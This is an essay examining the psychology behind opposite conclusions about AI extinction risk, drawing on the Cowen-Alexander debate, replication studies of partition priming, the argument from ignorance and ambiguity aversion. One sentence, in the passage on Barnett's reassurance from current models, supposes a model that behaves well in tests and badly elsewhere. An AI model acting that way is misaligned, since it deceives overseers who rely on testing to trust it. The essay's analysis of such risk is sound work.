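# Why people draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty about AI: the psychological evidence

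## One admission of ignorance, two opposite conclusions

People who disagree about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often agree that nobody knows how it will turn out. Some of them conclude that it is probably safe to proceed, others that it is too dangerous. Uncertainty about the outcome does not by itself favour danger over safety, or restraint over going ahead. A *directional conclusion*, meaning one that favours one side, must therefore rest on something else as well. Psychologists have described several habits of judgement that could lead people to one: how they divide a question into possibilities, their dislike of unknown odds, their preference for inaction or for the existing state of affairs, their reliance on feelings and vivid examples, and their wish to reach a particular answer. These habits could help explain the reasoning of both the *risk-concerned*, who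 think the chance of catastrophe from AI is substantial, and the *risk-skeptical*, who think it is very small.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, considered whether AI might wipe out humanity. Cowen (2023) wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow, and that nobody today is good at predicting even the medium-term results of such changes. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. Extinction by AI is then a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone might describe, and Cowen added that destruction is easier to put into words. He advised that "we should take the plunge."

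He had other premises. He imagined a reader asking whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and answered that staying on the ground is not an option. He argued that the long calm most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so the question is whether they will benefit from the disruption. He expected immense benefits from cheap intelligence, preferred an American lead to a Chinese one, and saw no prospect of international cooperation. He also supported work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and had funded some of it.

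The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought the argument was plainly mistaken. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution), Alexander (2023) coined that name for the step from having no idea how things could go to expecting that they will be fine. He found three stronger versions of the argument and rejected them all. First, Cowen might have meant that inventions almost never kill everyone, so without strong evidence we should stick to that low base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. Alexander objected that the rate depends on which cases count as similar. It is about 0% for a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, but about 100% for the dozen or so times, by his rough count, that a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one and wiped it out. Second, Cowen might have meant that extinction is only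 one possibility among many. Alexander objected that nobody has divided the possibilities into equally likely ones. Third, Cowen might have meant that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. In response, Alexander recalled doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans, when nobody had yet done a study.

Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction. He said that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement ("are bloxors greeblic?") should give it a 50% probability, and that anyone with a different figure needs to make a specific case for it.

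Both directions have recent examples. Geoffrey Irving was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He didn't claim the number was precise, but used it to express that several of the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved. He expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course, and concluded that the time to pause AI development is now. Irving also argues from what AI systems may be able and motivated to do, so ignorance is not his only premise, just as it was not Cowen's. Still, using 50% to express unsettled debate comes close to Alexander's rule for total uncertainty, and a 50% chance of extinction is hardly a neutral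 estimate.

On the other side, Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls our uncertainty about the long-term effects of speeding up or slowing down AI "profound". He concludes that governments should be very reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on people alive today for speculative benefits billions of years away. Since he expects AI to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity, he favours acceleration. He also thinks extinction is unlikely, but he supports that belief by pointing to the good behaviour of current models, not by appealing to our ignorance.

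The dispute remained heated in 2026. When Cowen was asked that year what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered, "Not much." In October, Alexander (2026) called Steven Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker (2026), a psychologist skeptical of AI risk, returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

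### How likely, what to do, and who must prove it

Alexander's summary does not quite match Cowen's argument. "It'll be fine" is a claim about how likely a bad outcome is, whereas "We should take the plunge" is a claim about what to do. Cowen supported the latter partly by arguing that standing still is impossible, in a passage that Alexander's long quotation omits. Cowen also called extinction a distant possibility, which is a claim about likelihood, and the charge of fallacy is much stronger against that claim.

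People can agree on how likely a bad outcome is and still disagree about what to do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says in an interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026), that he finds even a 1% chance of a really bad outcome unacceptable. Barnett would accept delaying AI by one year if that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not delaying it by ten years to cut the probability by one point. He estimates that nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die during that decade. The two men could easily want different policies even if both estimated the risk at 1%.

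People also draw opposite conclusions about the burden of proof, meaning which side has to make its case and which side wins if neither does. Barnett favors "a presumption of liberty, not caution", arguing that caution across a whole society requires coercion and so is not a natural starting point. By contrast, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology humanity might not survive warrants urgent research and precautions, and he asks dissenters which premise they reject. One commenter replied that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and that the burden lies on whoever makes them. Another doubted that it lies on people who merely call the chance non-negligible, given that serious scientists are trying to build the technology. More facts might not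 have ended their argument because, as the second commenter observed, they probably already had most of the same evidence.

Cowen and Alexander have each tried to shift the burden of proof to the other camp. In 2023, Alexander asked for Cowen's specific case. Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions an investor could use. Yglesias doubts that the challenge separates the camps, because the investment advice safety-minded people have given him is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

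These distinctions matter because some biases distort what people believe and others distort what they choose. Someone betting on a fair die knows the probabilities. Decision theorists call this *risk*. If the die may have been loaded, the bettor knows the probabilities only vaguely or not at all, and they call this *ambiguity*. *Ambiguity aversion* means preferring a bet with known odds to a comparable bet with unknown odds. A gambler may avoid the suspect die even if he thinks his number has a one-in-six chance of coming up on either die.

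Ambiguity aversion can therefore help explain why someone refuses to go ahead with a technology whose odds nobody knows, but not, by itself, why that person thinks catastrophe is likely. The aversion would lead to that belief only through a further mechanism, such as a tendency to adjust one's estimates to suit a choice already made.

### Why a shared bias is not enough

A bias that pushes everyone the same way cannot explain why there are two camps. If everyone disliked unknown odds equally and saw building advanced AI as the bet with unknown odds, then everyone who admits ignorance should want restraint, and Cowen should be calling for a pause. An explanation based on bias must also identify something on which the camps differ.

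Some people may dislike unknown odds much more than others, or people may see the choice differently. Irving treats a pause as a way to avoid the gamble, whereas Cowen thinks the old stability is ending whatever anyone does, so he sees unknown odds in restraint too. The same dislike could then push the two men in opposite directions. Under either explanation, the difference has to come before the conclusion. If a survey found that risk-concerned people dislike uncertainty about AI more than others do, they might have acquired the dislike by becoming worried. Some differences may also have little to do with bias. A person who classes AI with past inventions and a person who classes it with successor species will get opposite base rates even if both reason soundly.

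*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces suspicion of new technologies to a general avoidance of uncertainty and notes that tolerance for ambiguity varies between national cultures. That variation does not explain why Cowen and Alexander reach opposite conclusions, since both are American.

Earlier writers who applied the psychology of bias to these questions mostly wanted to know why people neglect large dangers. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) reviewed about ten effects, including hindsight bias, overconfidence and bystanders' reluctance to act in an emergency. Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known pessimists about AI, suggested that people may underestimate extinction risks because humanity has never experienced an extinction event. But some of the biases on his list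 can also make people overestimate danger. He noted that a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less probable, and he applied this to detailed predictions of disaster as well as to detailed reassurances.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch compiled a shorter list for a 2018 draft on research into existential safety, cut it after a prospective coauthor objected, and published it years later as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. He chose the effects partly because they had reproduced well when many others had not. They include the illusion of control, optimism about one's own risks, escalating commitment to a failing project, and the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they encounter often. Nearly all of these would lead people to underrate the danger, but Critch says scope insensitivity, a weak response to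 differences in scale, could produce errors in either direction.

Mere exposure at least suggests a difference between groups, because developers spend far more time with their systems than outsiders do. But Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading AI developers, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. His case does not refute a general tendency, but it shows the need for comparisons between people who differ in exposure, in addition to evidence that exposure breeds liking.

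### How far to trust the experiments

Critch was right to ask which effects had reproduced. A *direct replication* is a new study that repeats an earlier one as closely as possible to see whether the result returns. Researchers also want to know whether it returns at the same strength, which they express as an *effect size*. For two groups the usual measure is

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

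where the standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. (The variant *g* adds a correction for small samples.) If scores follow the familiar bell curve, then at d = 0.5 a random member of the higher-scoring group beats a random member of the other about 64% of the time. At d = 0.2 the figure is about 56%, not far from a coin toss.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Of these claims, 55% replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant result in the original direction. (A result is normally called statistically significant if one at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect.) Counted by paper,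 the rate was 49%, both overall and for the 58 psychology papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which for two groups of equal size is roughly a drop from d = 0.5 to d = 0.2. So a reader who knows nothing else about a published positive finding should give it about even odds of replicating and expect less than half the reported effect.

Selection explains part of the shrinkage. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the reported results were significant, and when researchers and editors favour positive results, published effects will be too large on average. *Registered reports* remove that incentive because reviewers assess and accept a study's plan before anyone collects the data. Publication then does not depend on the result, so these studies deserve extra weight. Several of Critch's effects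 rest on meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies, but pooling does not remove the selection that went into publishing them.

The figure of one half depends on how success is defined. When Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen criteria, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. They warn that a single failure does not show the original claim to be wrong, because the new study may have missed a real effect by chance or differed from the old one in some way that mattered. For example, someone repeating a 2009 experiment that used President Obama as its example has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. Most of the classic experiments on bias are also older than the papers in this sample and need checking one at a time. A successful replication does not prove that the experimenters interpreted their result correctly, since both studies may share a flaw. Even a laboratory effect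 that replicates every time may have nothing to do with why Irving wants a pause and Cowen does not.

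## How listing the possibilities produces a probability

Someone who knows nothing about a question can still estimate a probability by counting the possible answers. If ten strangers enter a competition, a one-in-ten chance for each seems fair. Psychologists call this starting point an *ignorance prior*, which gives every possibility the person has in mind an equal probability. But people can divide most questions into possibilities in more than one way, and each way produces different probabilities. Their judgments tend to shift with the number of possibilities they divide the question into, which is called *partition dependence*.

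### Is Sunday one of two possibilities or one of seven?

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) changed how people divided the possibilities by wording the same question in two ways. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. That wording suggests two outcomes, Sunday hotter or Sunday not hotter, and splitting the probability evenly between them gives 50%. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes, one for each day, and an even split gives 14%.

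In the first experiment, 94 people answered this question and two like it, about a lacrosse title and a share price. In the group that saw the two-outcome wording, 19% of answers were one half, compared with 8% in the other group. The other group's wording suggested the full set of days, teams or shares, and 49% of its answers matched an even split over that set, compared with 19% in the two-outcome group.

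Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether mentioning a whole set of rivals simply makes people give lower numbers by asking whether the hottest day would fall on a weekday. For this question, the seven-day division favours the higher answer, five in seven or 71%, and people who saw that wording did answer higher, averaging 72% against 61%. In another experiment, a company would hire 10 of its 100 applicants, and people read a letter describing one of them as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chances was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested the whole pool. People evidently used the letter, but the starting probability suggested by the wording still influenced their estimates.

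In the last experiment, people chose between a sure payment and a riskier one that depended on General Motors rising more that day than the other 29 shares in the Dow Jones index. Among those who saw the two-outcome wording, 23% chose the bet, compared with 11% of the rest.

These were small experiments, with only 42 people in the weekday one. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of them as a registered report with 603 Americans recruited online. Each participant answered every question, always in the same style of wording. For the five probability questions the results were as follows, with the two-outcome wording first in each pair:

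| Question | Even split suggested | Average answer | d in 2025 | d in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% / 14% | 32% / 27% | 0.25 | 0.55 (first three questions together) |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 28% / 25% | 0.15 | |
| IBM rises most in the Dow Jones | 50% / 3% | 20% / 18% | 0.08 | |
| Hottest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 57% / 67% | 0.48 | 0.87 |
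| The applicant gets the job | 50% / 10% | 60% / 48% | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The weather and job results clearly replicated. The lacrosse result was borderline, significant when Ding and Feldman compared the ranking of answers but not when they compared averages, and the share-price result did not replicate. The effect on choices did not replicate either, as 21% took the bet under the two-outcome wording and 24% under the other, a small difference in the wrong direction. Fox and Rottenstreich had paid some participants according to their choices, whereas Ding and Feldman paid everyone a flat fee, so the replication was not a perfect test. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, codes it as mixed. Both labels seem fair, because the effect on stated probabilities is real but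 mostly smaller than Fox and Rottenstreich reported, and the evidence that it affects decisions is weak.

The evidence is also mixed on a related claim, that the way options are grouped affects what people choose. In an earlier experiment, people picking sweets from several bowls spread their picks across the bowls, so the grouping affected what they took. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, found that such groupings did not reliably affect decisions, though they did not dispute partition dependence in general.

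The wording also affected people less than the theory might suggest, because many people think of the seven days without prompting. Of those asked whether Sunday would be hotter than the other days, only 19% answered within five points of 50%, and 34% answered within five points of one in seven.

### From the same evidence to 23% or 7%

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that a typical person starts by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjusts too little for what they know. A simple formula illustrates the idea:

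$$\text{judged probability} = w \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1 - w)\,p$$

Here *n* is the number of possibilities the person considers, *p* is the probability supported by their evidence alone, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to an even split. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of catastrophe and *w* is 0.4. If the person considers two outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, the judged probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23. If they consider ten outcomes, it is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. Two people with identical evidence would therefore report 23% and 7%, and one might well sound alarmed and the other calm.

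A *w* of 0.4 is towards the top of the range that Ding and Feldman's averages suggest, on a rough estimate. If their two groups had the same evidence, *w* is the gap between the average answers divided by the gap between the two even splits. That gives 0.47 for the weekday question, 0.31 for the job, 0.15 for Sunday and less than 0.1 for lacrosse and shares. At 0.15, the two people would report about 12% and 6%, which still differ by a factor of two. The estimates are probably somewhat low, because they assume that everyone adopted the division the wording suggested.

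Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, so it should be strongest where they know least. Leading experts in decision analysis still showed it, so skill in handling probabilities is evidently not enough to remove it. Fox and Clemen also considered other explanations, such as that listed events come to mind more easily or that participants guess what the experimenter wants, and concluded that these could not fully account for the effect. Answering with a range does not help much either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper estimates also depended on how the possibilities were divided.

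The formula assumes that catastrophe appears on the list once. If it appears several times, its starting share is larger, just as weekdays make up five of the seven days in a week. A long list is therefore reassuring only if most of its entries are harmless. Someone who lists ten futures, five of them different routes to disaster, starts at 50% and ends up at 23% again.

### Counting the futures of AI

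Cowen put catastrophe on a par with every other distant future, and in such a long list its probability looks small. He also complained that people become more pessimistic the longer they talk about the future of AI, because destruction is so easy to describe. Partition dependence offers one reason this might happen, since each newly described disaster adds another entry to the list.

Alexander argued against the long list with a story about an alien starship a hundred miles long. Perhaps the aliens want to study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion, or they are long dead. One could add dozens of harmless endings and put "the aliens kill all humans" at the bottom. It would be absurd to count the endings and conclude that the danger is 1%, or that inventing more of them could lower it below 0.5%. The endings are not equally likely or equally specific. Alexander asks whether aliens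 who must ritually give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years should count as one scenario, just as aliens who want to study us do.

But his own rule, that total uncertainty about a statement means 50%, is also an even split, between the statement and its denial. Consider three predictions for the year 2100: humanity is extinct, humanity is alive and richer than today, or humanity is alive and no richer. Someone who claims total uncertainty about each and follows the rule must give each 50%, which adds up to 150%.

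The rule is more defensible for Alexander's example, "bloxors are greeblic". A person who understands neither word can't tell whether the claim is narrow or broad, and has no more reason to accept it than to reject it. But everyone understands what extinction is and knows at least something that bears on it. Alexander doesn't use the rule to reach his own figure of 33%, which he says comes from thinking about the question a lot. His demand that anyone with a figure other than 50% make a specific case favours an even chance of extinction, because it lets that figure stand without a defence.

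Taken literally, Cowen's list would favour calm and Alexander's rule would favour alarm, though both men admit the same ignorance. We don't know whether either man reasoned this way, and none of these experiments asked anyone about AI. If partition dependence does operate here, people who think of many futures should tend to give lower estimates of doom than people who ask only "doom or not?" It would still be unclear why they divide the future differently, and someone who is already worried may find it natural to ask only about doom.

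The mechanism also can't explain the most extreme pessimists. If someone's evidence supports a 95% chance of catastrophe, the two-outcome split lowers their estimate, to 77% if *w* is 0.4.

### Which past cases to count

Past cases look like firmer ground than imagined futures, because they happened. But the past does not come sorted into groups. Alexander's two base rates for extinction were about 0% for major inventions and about 100% for species succeeded by a more intelligent one. Suppose a person accepts both, rounds them to 0% and 100%, and has confidence *q* that AI belongs with the successor species. The chance of extinction is then

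$$q \times 100\% + (1 - q) \times 0\% = q$$

The probability now depends only on the person's confidence about how to classify AI, and not on the history. The two camps were already arguing about that classification.

Someone with no opinion on that might split their confidence evenly between the two groups and get 50%. If they then think of a third group, such as past weapons, none of which has killed everyone, an even split gives 33%. So people who choose comparison groups can still end up relying on an even split.

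Alexander reports that people on the forum LessWrong call this exchange of base rates "reference class tennis", and he thinks one needs arguments for preferring one base rate to another. Such arguments would have to be about causes. If earlier species lost out because they were competing with creatures that pursued their own ends, the relevance of their example depends largely on whether AI systems will also pursue their own ends. If what matters is that people design a technology and correct it when it goes wrong, the inventions are the better guide. Two people could disagree about this without either being biased, because the choice of comparison, unlike partition dependence, can rest on reasons.

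### When "no evidence" is evidence

Other people, without listing the possibilities, conclude that AI won't destroy us because there is no evidence that it will. Logicians call this an *argument from ignorance*, and since John Locke they have generally treated it as a fallacy. The standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Yet "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" sounds reasonable, at least if someone has looked for them. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that probability theory explains why some arguments of this form are stronger than others.

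Let *h* be the probability of a danger before anyone looks, and *s* the chance that the search would have found the danger if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{h(1-s)}{h(1-s) + (1-h)}$$

The more likely a search was to catch a danger that existed, the more finding nothing lowers the probability of that danger. If the probability starts at 50%, finding nothing lowers it to 9% after a search that would have caught the danger nine times in ten, but only to 47% after a search that would have caught it one time in ten. If nobody has looked, *s* is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

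People seem to grasp at least part of this. In Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 experiment, readers of short dialogues were more convinced by fifty tests than by one. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005), Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport and the dangers of cloning. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should now be. Arguments for a positive claim scored 4.53 and arguments for a negative one scored 4.27. The source of the evidence mattered far more. Arguments from more reliable sources scored 5.58, while those from less reliable sources, such as street interviews with passers-by, scored 3.21.

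Their second experiment, with 72 students, tested the form of the ghost argument, in which a lack of evidence against something counts as evidence for it. Hahn and colleagues use a staff picnic to explain why this can be reasonable. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, the fact that Smith hasn't declined is no evidence that he is coming, but if everyone has replied, it means he is. Philosophers call a record *epistemically closed* if it would contain the fact in question were that fact true, and records can be more or less closed. Participants judged arguments based on a train timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and newspaper reports, and their ratings varied with both the record and the form of the argument. Arguments of the ghost form averaged 3.36 out of 10, well above zero. In the library case they scored 6.16, higher than the 4.0 for the ordinary form, "no evidence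 that X, so not X".

These participants judged what a fictional character or a reader should believe about everyday topics, so the results do not show how well people reason when the stakes are high or when they have already taken a side. But the results do count against the idea that everyone who argues from missing evidence makes the same mistake.

How much a lack of evidence tells us varies from case to case. *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health* (Cummings, 2015) compares two cases from the history of BSE, or mad cow disease. British officials correctly said there was no evidence that people could catch BSE. But diseases of this type can take decades to show symptoms, so in the early years the lack of human cases was only weak evidence that people were safe. As late as January 1994, the Chief Medical Officer said there was no evidence "whatever" that BSE caused the human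 illness known as CJD. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had passed to humans. The second case concerns scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. Investigators in a French study had tracked CJD for 15 years and reviewed the world literature. They found no sign that scrapie infected people, and Cummings thinks they could reasonably conclude that it didn't. Their conclusion then became a basis for assessing the risk from BSE. This is another example of the reference-class problem, because a well-supported finding about one disease was applied to another that resembled it.

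How much a reassuring record on AI should count depends on whether a real danger would have shown up in it by now. Barnett's point about the good behaviour of current models is strong to the extent that dangerous future systems would have recognisable forerunners today. If the danger appears only in much more capable systems, or if a model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, good behaviour so far is more like the reassuring record in the early years of BSE. The argument for alarm can fail in the same way. "Nobody has shown that advanced AI is safe, so it is dangerous" has the same form as the ghost argument. It is strong only if researchers would probably have shown AI to be safe by now if it were, and in a young field they might easily not have.

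Accusing the other camp of shifting the burden of proof does not help much. Hahn and colleagues point out that missing evidence is sometimes a good reason for a conclusion, so the accusation assumes that the argument is weak without explaining why. They explain that the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved otherwise is weak because we have little confidence that our tests would detect a ghost, and we thought ghosts unlikely to begin with. For AI, the risk-concerned and the risk-skeptical disagree about both corresponding factors: how likely catastrophe was at the outset, and how likely we would be to have seen signs of it.

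## Ambiguity aversion and the dislike of unknown odds

Partition dependence changes the probability a person reports, but even after settling on a probability, a person may be unwilling to bet on it because it is only a guess. This reluctance is called ambiguity aversion. Nobody knows the odds on advanced AI, but the experiments suggest that this does not necessarily lead people to side with the risk-concerned and hold back. Many people do not dislike unknown odds, others dislike them only in some situations, and restraint may have unknown odds too.

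### Two urns and no single probability

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, and *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) sets out the problem. The first urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the player doesn't know how many of each.

Suppose the player wins a prize for drawing a red ball and may choose the urn. Most people choose the first. If they are going by probability alone, they must think the second urn gives less than a 50% chance of red. That could be reasonable, since someone may have filled it mostly with black balls. But most people also choose the first urn when black wins instead, so they must also think the second gives less than a 50% chance of black.

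No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain choosing the first urn for both bets. Every ball in the second urn is red or black, so if *p* is the chance of red, the chance of black is 1 − *p*. Preferring the first urn for a bet on red implies that *p* is below 0.5, but preferring it for a bet on black implies that *p* is above 0.5. People who choose the first urn both times are avoiding the second because they don't know its odds.

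Ellsberg's examples were hypothetical, but many later experiments confirmed the pattern. Its strength depends on the set-up. Ellsberg's other version uses one urn, in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are two other colours in an unknown mix, and players choose between bets on different colours. Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, cite a review that found an average of 66% of answers were ambiguity averse across ten studies with two urns, but only 27% across seven studies with one. They suspected that people with a single urn find it harder to see which bet has the unknown odds. But making this clearer in their own experiment had little effect, so the reason for the gap remains uncertain.

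### Putting a number on the dislike

Economists often describe these choices with a formula called *alpha-maxmin*. It assumes that a person considers a range of probabilities instead of just one. Each probability gives an option an expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are. The value of the option to that person is a mixture of the two extremes:

$$V = a \times (\text{worst expected value}) + (1 - a) \times (\text{best expected value})$$

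Here *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to the worst case. Suppose the prize is $100 and the person thinks the second urn might contain any proportion of red balls. The worst expected value is $0 and the best is $100, so with an *a* of 0.6 a bet on that urn is worth $40, whichever colour wins. A bet on the first urn is worth $50, so this person chooses the first urn both times, as most people do. A person whose *a* is below 0.5 would choose the second urn both times, which economists call ambiguity seeking.

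The formula describes choices and is not advice. It leaves out everything between the two extremes, and nothing in it justifies one value of *a* over another.

*Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2015) measured ambiguity aversion in a representative survey of more than 3,000 Americans. Respondents could win $15 by drawing a purple ball, either from a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls or from a box with an unknown mix. If they chose the known box, the next question offered one with fewer purple balls, and so on until they had roughly no preference between the two. A person who finds the unknown box only as good as a known 30% chance of winning is in effect willing to accept odds 20 percentage points below 50% to avoid ambiguity.

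Dimmock and colleagues estimated an *a* of 0.56 for the average respondent, which is only slightly averse. Individuals differed widely, with 52% averse, 38% seeking and 10% neutral. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed many investment choices by each of 154 people and also found that the best-fitting *a* was usually just above 0.5. Alpha-maxmin described 43% of these people better than a single set of probabilities did, but the single set, which does not allow for Ellsberg's pattern, did better for 45%.

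### Going ahead or pausing

The formula shows how two people could agree about the uncertainty of AI and still disagree about a pause. In an invented example, success is worth 100, catastrophe is worth −300, and both people think the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 30% if development goes ahead. Going ahead has an expected value of 96 at best and −20 at worst, while a pause has a known value of 30.

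For a person with an *a* of 0.7, going ahead is worth

$$0.7 \times (-20) + 0.3 \times 96 = 14.8$$

which is less than 30, so this person wants the pause. For a neutral person, with an *a* of 0.5, going ahead is worth 38, so that person wants to proceed. The turning point is an *a* of about 0.57. With these numbers, a small difference in how much two people dislike unknown odds would be enough to put them on opposite sides.

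Now suppose a pause is uncertain as well. Perhaps it gives researchers time to solve the safety problems, or perhaps a less careful country takes the lead, and its expected value could be anywhere from −30 to 90. For the person with an *a* of 0.7, pausing now scores

$$0.7 \times (-30) + 0.3 \times 90 = 6$$

and going ahead wins with 14.8. Nothing about the person has changed, but the pause no longer offers a way out of the gamble. Irving's view of a pause is closer to the first calculation, and Cowen's to the second.

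But the second calculation does not show that ambiguity aversion can favour going ahead, because going ahead has both the better worst case and the better best case, and so wins at every value of *a*. The aversion itself favours going ahead only when pausing has the wider range of expected values. Suppose a pause would work very well under a lasting international agreement and very badly without one, so that its expected value could be anywhere from −60 to 140. Then only people who dislike unknown odds would go ahead. A neutral person would narrowly prefer to pause, by 40 to 38, but a person with an *a* of 0.7 would score the pause at 0 and go ahead.

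Ambiguity aversion therefore pushes people towards whichever option they think has the narrower range of expected values. The camps could be equally averse to ambiguity but disagree about which option has the narrower range. Some people may see restraint as less ambiguous just because they treat it as the default, though that would be a different bias.

One choice about a pause can't reveal whether someone is ambiguity averse. In the first example, the person with an *a* of 0.7 behaves exactly like someone who is indifferent to ambiguity and believes the chance of catastrophe is 21.3%. Ellsberg needed a bet on red and a bet on black to distinguish a dislike of unknown odds from a belief about what the odds are. The equivalent for AI would be a bet that catastrophe happens and a bet that it doesn't, but nobody could collect on the first, so researchers would have to use milder outcomes.

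### Likely and unlikely, gains and losses

People's attitude to unknown odds also depends on how likely the event seems. Dimmock and colleagues asked about boxes with balls of ten colours. When nine of the ten colours won, 58% of respondents preferred known odds, but when only one won, 60% preferred unknown odds. According to Voorhoeve and colleagues, *Ambiguity aversion is the exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) also found that people who avoid unknown odds on fairly likely gains may seek them on unlikely ones.

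The usual explanation is *likelihood insensitivity*. People respond too little to differences in probability, so they treat unlikely and likely events as closer to fifty-fifty than they are. The estimates by Dimmock and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Let *p* be the chance of winning if all colours are equally common. In their model, the average respondent has 60% confidence in *p* and leaves the other 40% open, so the range of probabilities runs from 0.6*p* to 0.6*p* + 0.4. Applying an *a* of 0.56 to that range gives

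$$\text{equivalent known chance} = 0.6\,p + 0.176$$

The average respondent would thus treat an unknown box like a known 24% chance if one colour in ten wins, a 48% chance if one in two wins, and a 72% chance if nine in ten win. This formula has the same form as the one for partition dependence, but it pulls every estimate towards 44%, however the person divides the question.

Insensitivity also appears outside laboratory experiments with boxes and urns. In *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) offered almost 2,200 Dutch adults bets on the Amsterdam stock index, in six rounds between 2018 and 2021. On average, people valued a bet that the index would rise by more than 10% in six months the same as a known 36% chance of winning, and they gave the same value to a bet that it would fall by more than 5%. A bet that paid in either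 case ought to be worth about 72%, but they valued it at 42%.

Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, ran two experiments with stock indices and included losses as well as gains. They found a *fourfold pattern*:

| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Prefer known odds | Prefer unknown odds |
| Loss | Prefer unknown odds | Prefer known odds |

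Insensitivity can explain all four cells. If vague odds make an unlikely event seem more likely, they make a small chance of a prize more attractive and a small chance of a loss more worrying. If they make a likely event seem less likely, the effects reverse.

Results from other studies are more consistent for gains than for losses. Dimmock and colleagues also found that people tended to seek unknown odds when facing losses, but those questions were hypothetical. L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, but much weaker aversion for losses. They also found insensitivity in every country, but hardly any outright preference for unknown odds, either for losses or for small probabilities. Voorhoeve and colleagues found no shift away from aversion when they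 presented the same bets as losses.

The findings may conflict because it is difficult to make people lose money in an experiment. Voorhoeve and colleagues gave each person 25 one-pound coins, of which they could lose up to 20. L'Haridon and colleagues also took losses out of money they had provided. Participants may not have felt that this money was theirs. Dimmock and colleagues avoided the problem by using hypothetical losses, but this left their respondents with nothing at stake. This explanation is far from certain, because an earlier test that l'Haridon and colleagues cite found no difference between losses from such a gift and real losses. Most studies find less ambiguity aversion for losses than for gains, but it is less clear whether people prefer unknown odds when a loss is likely.

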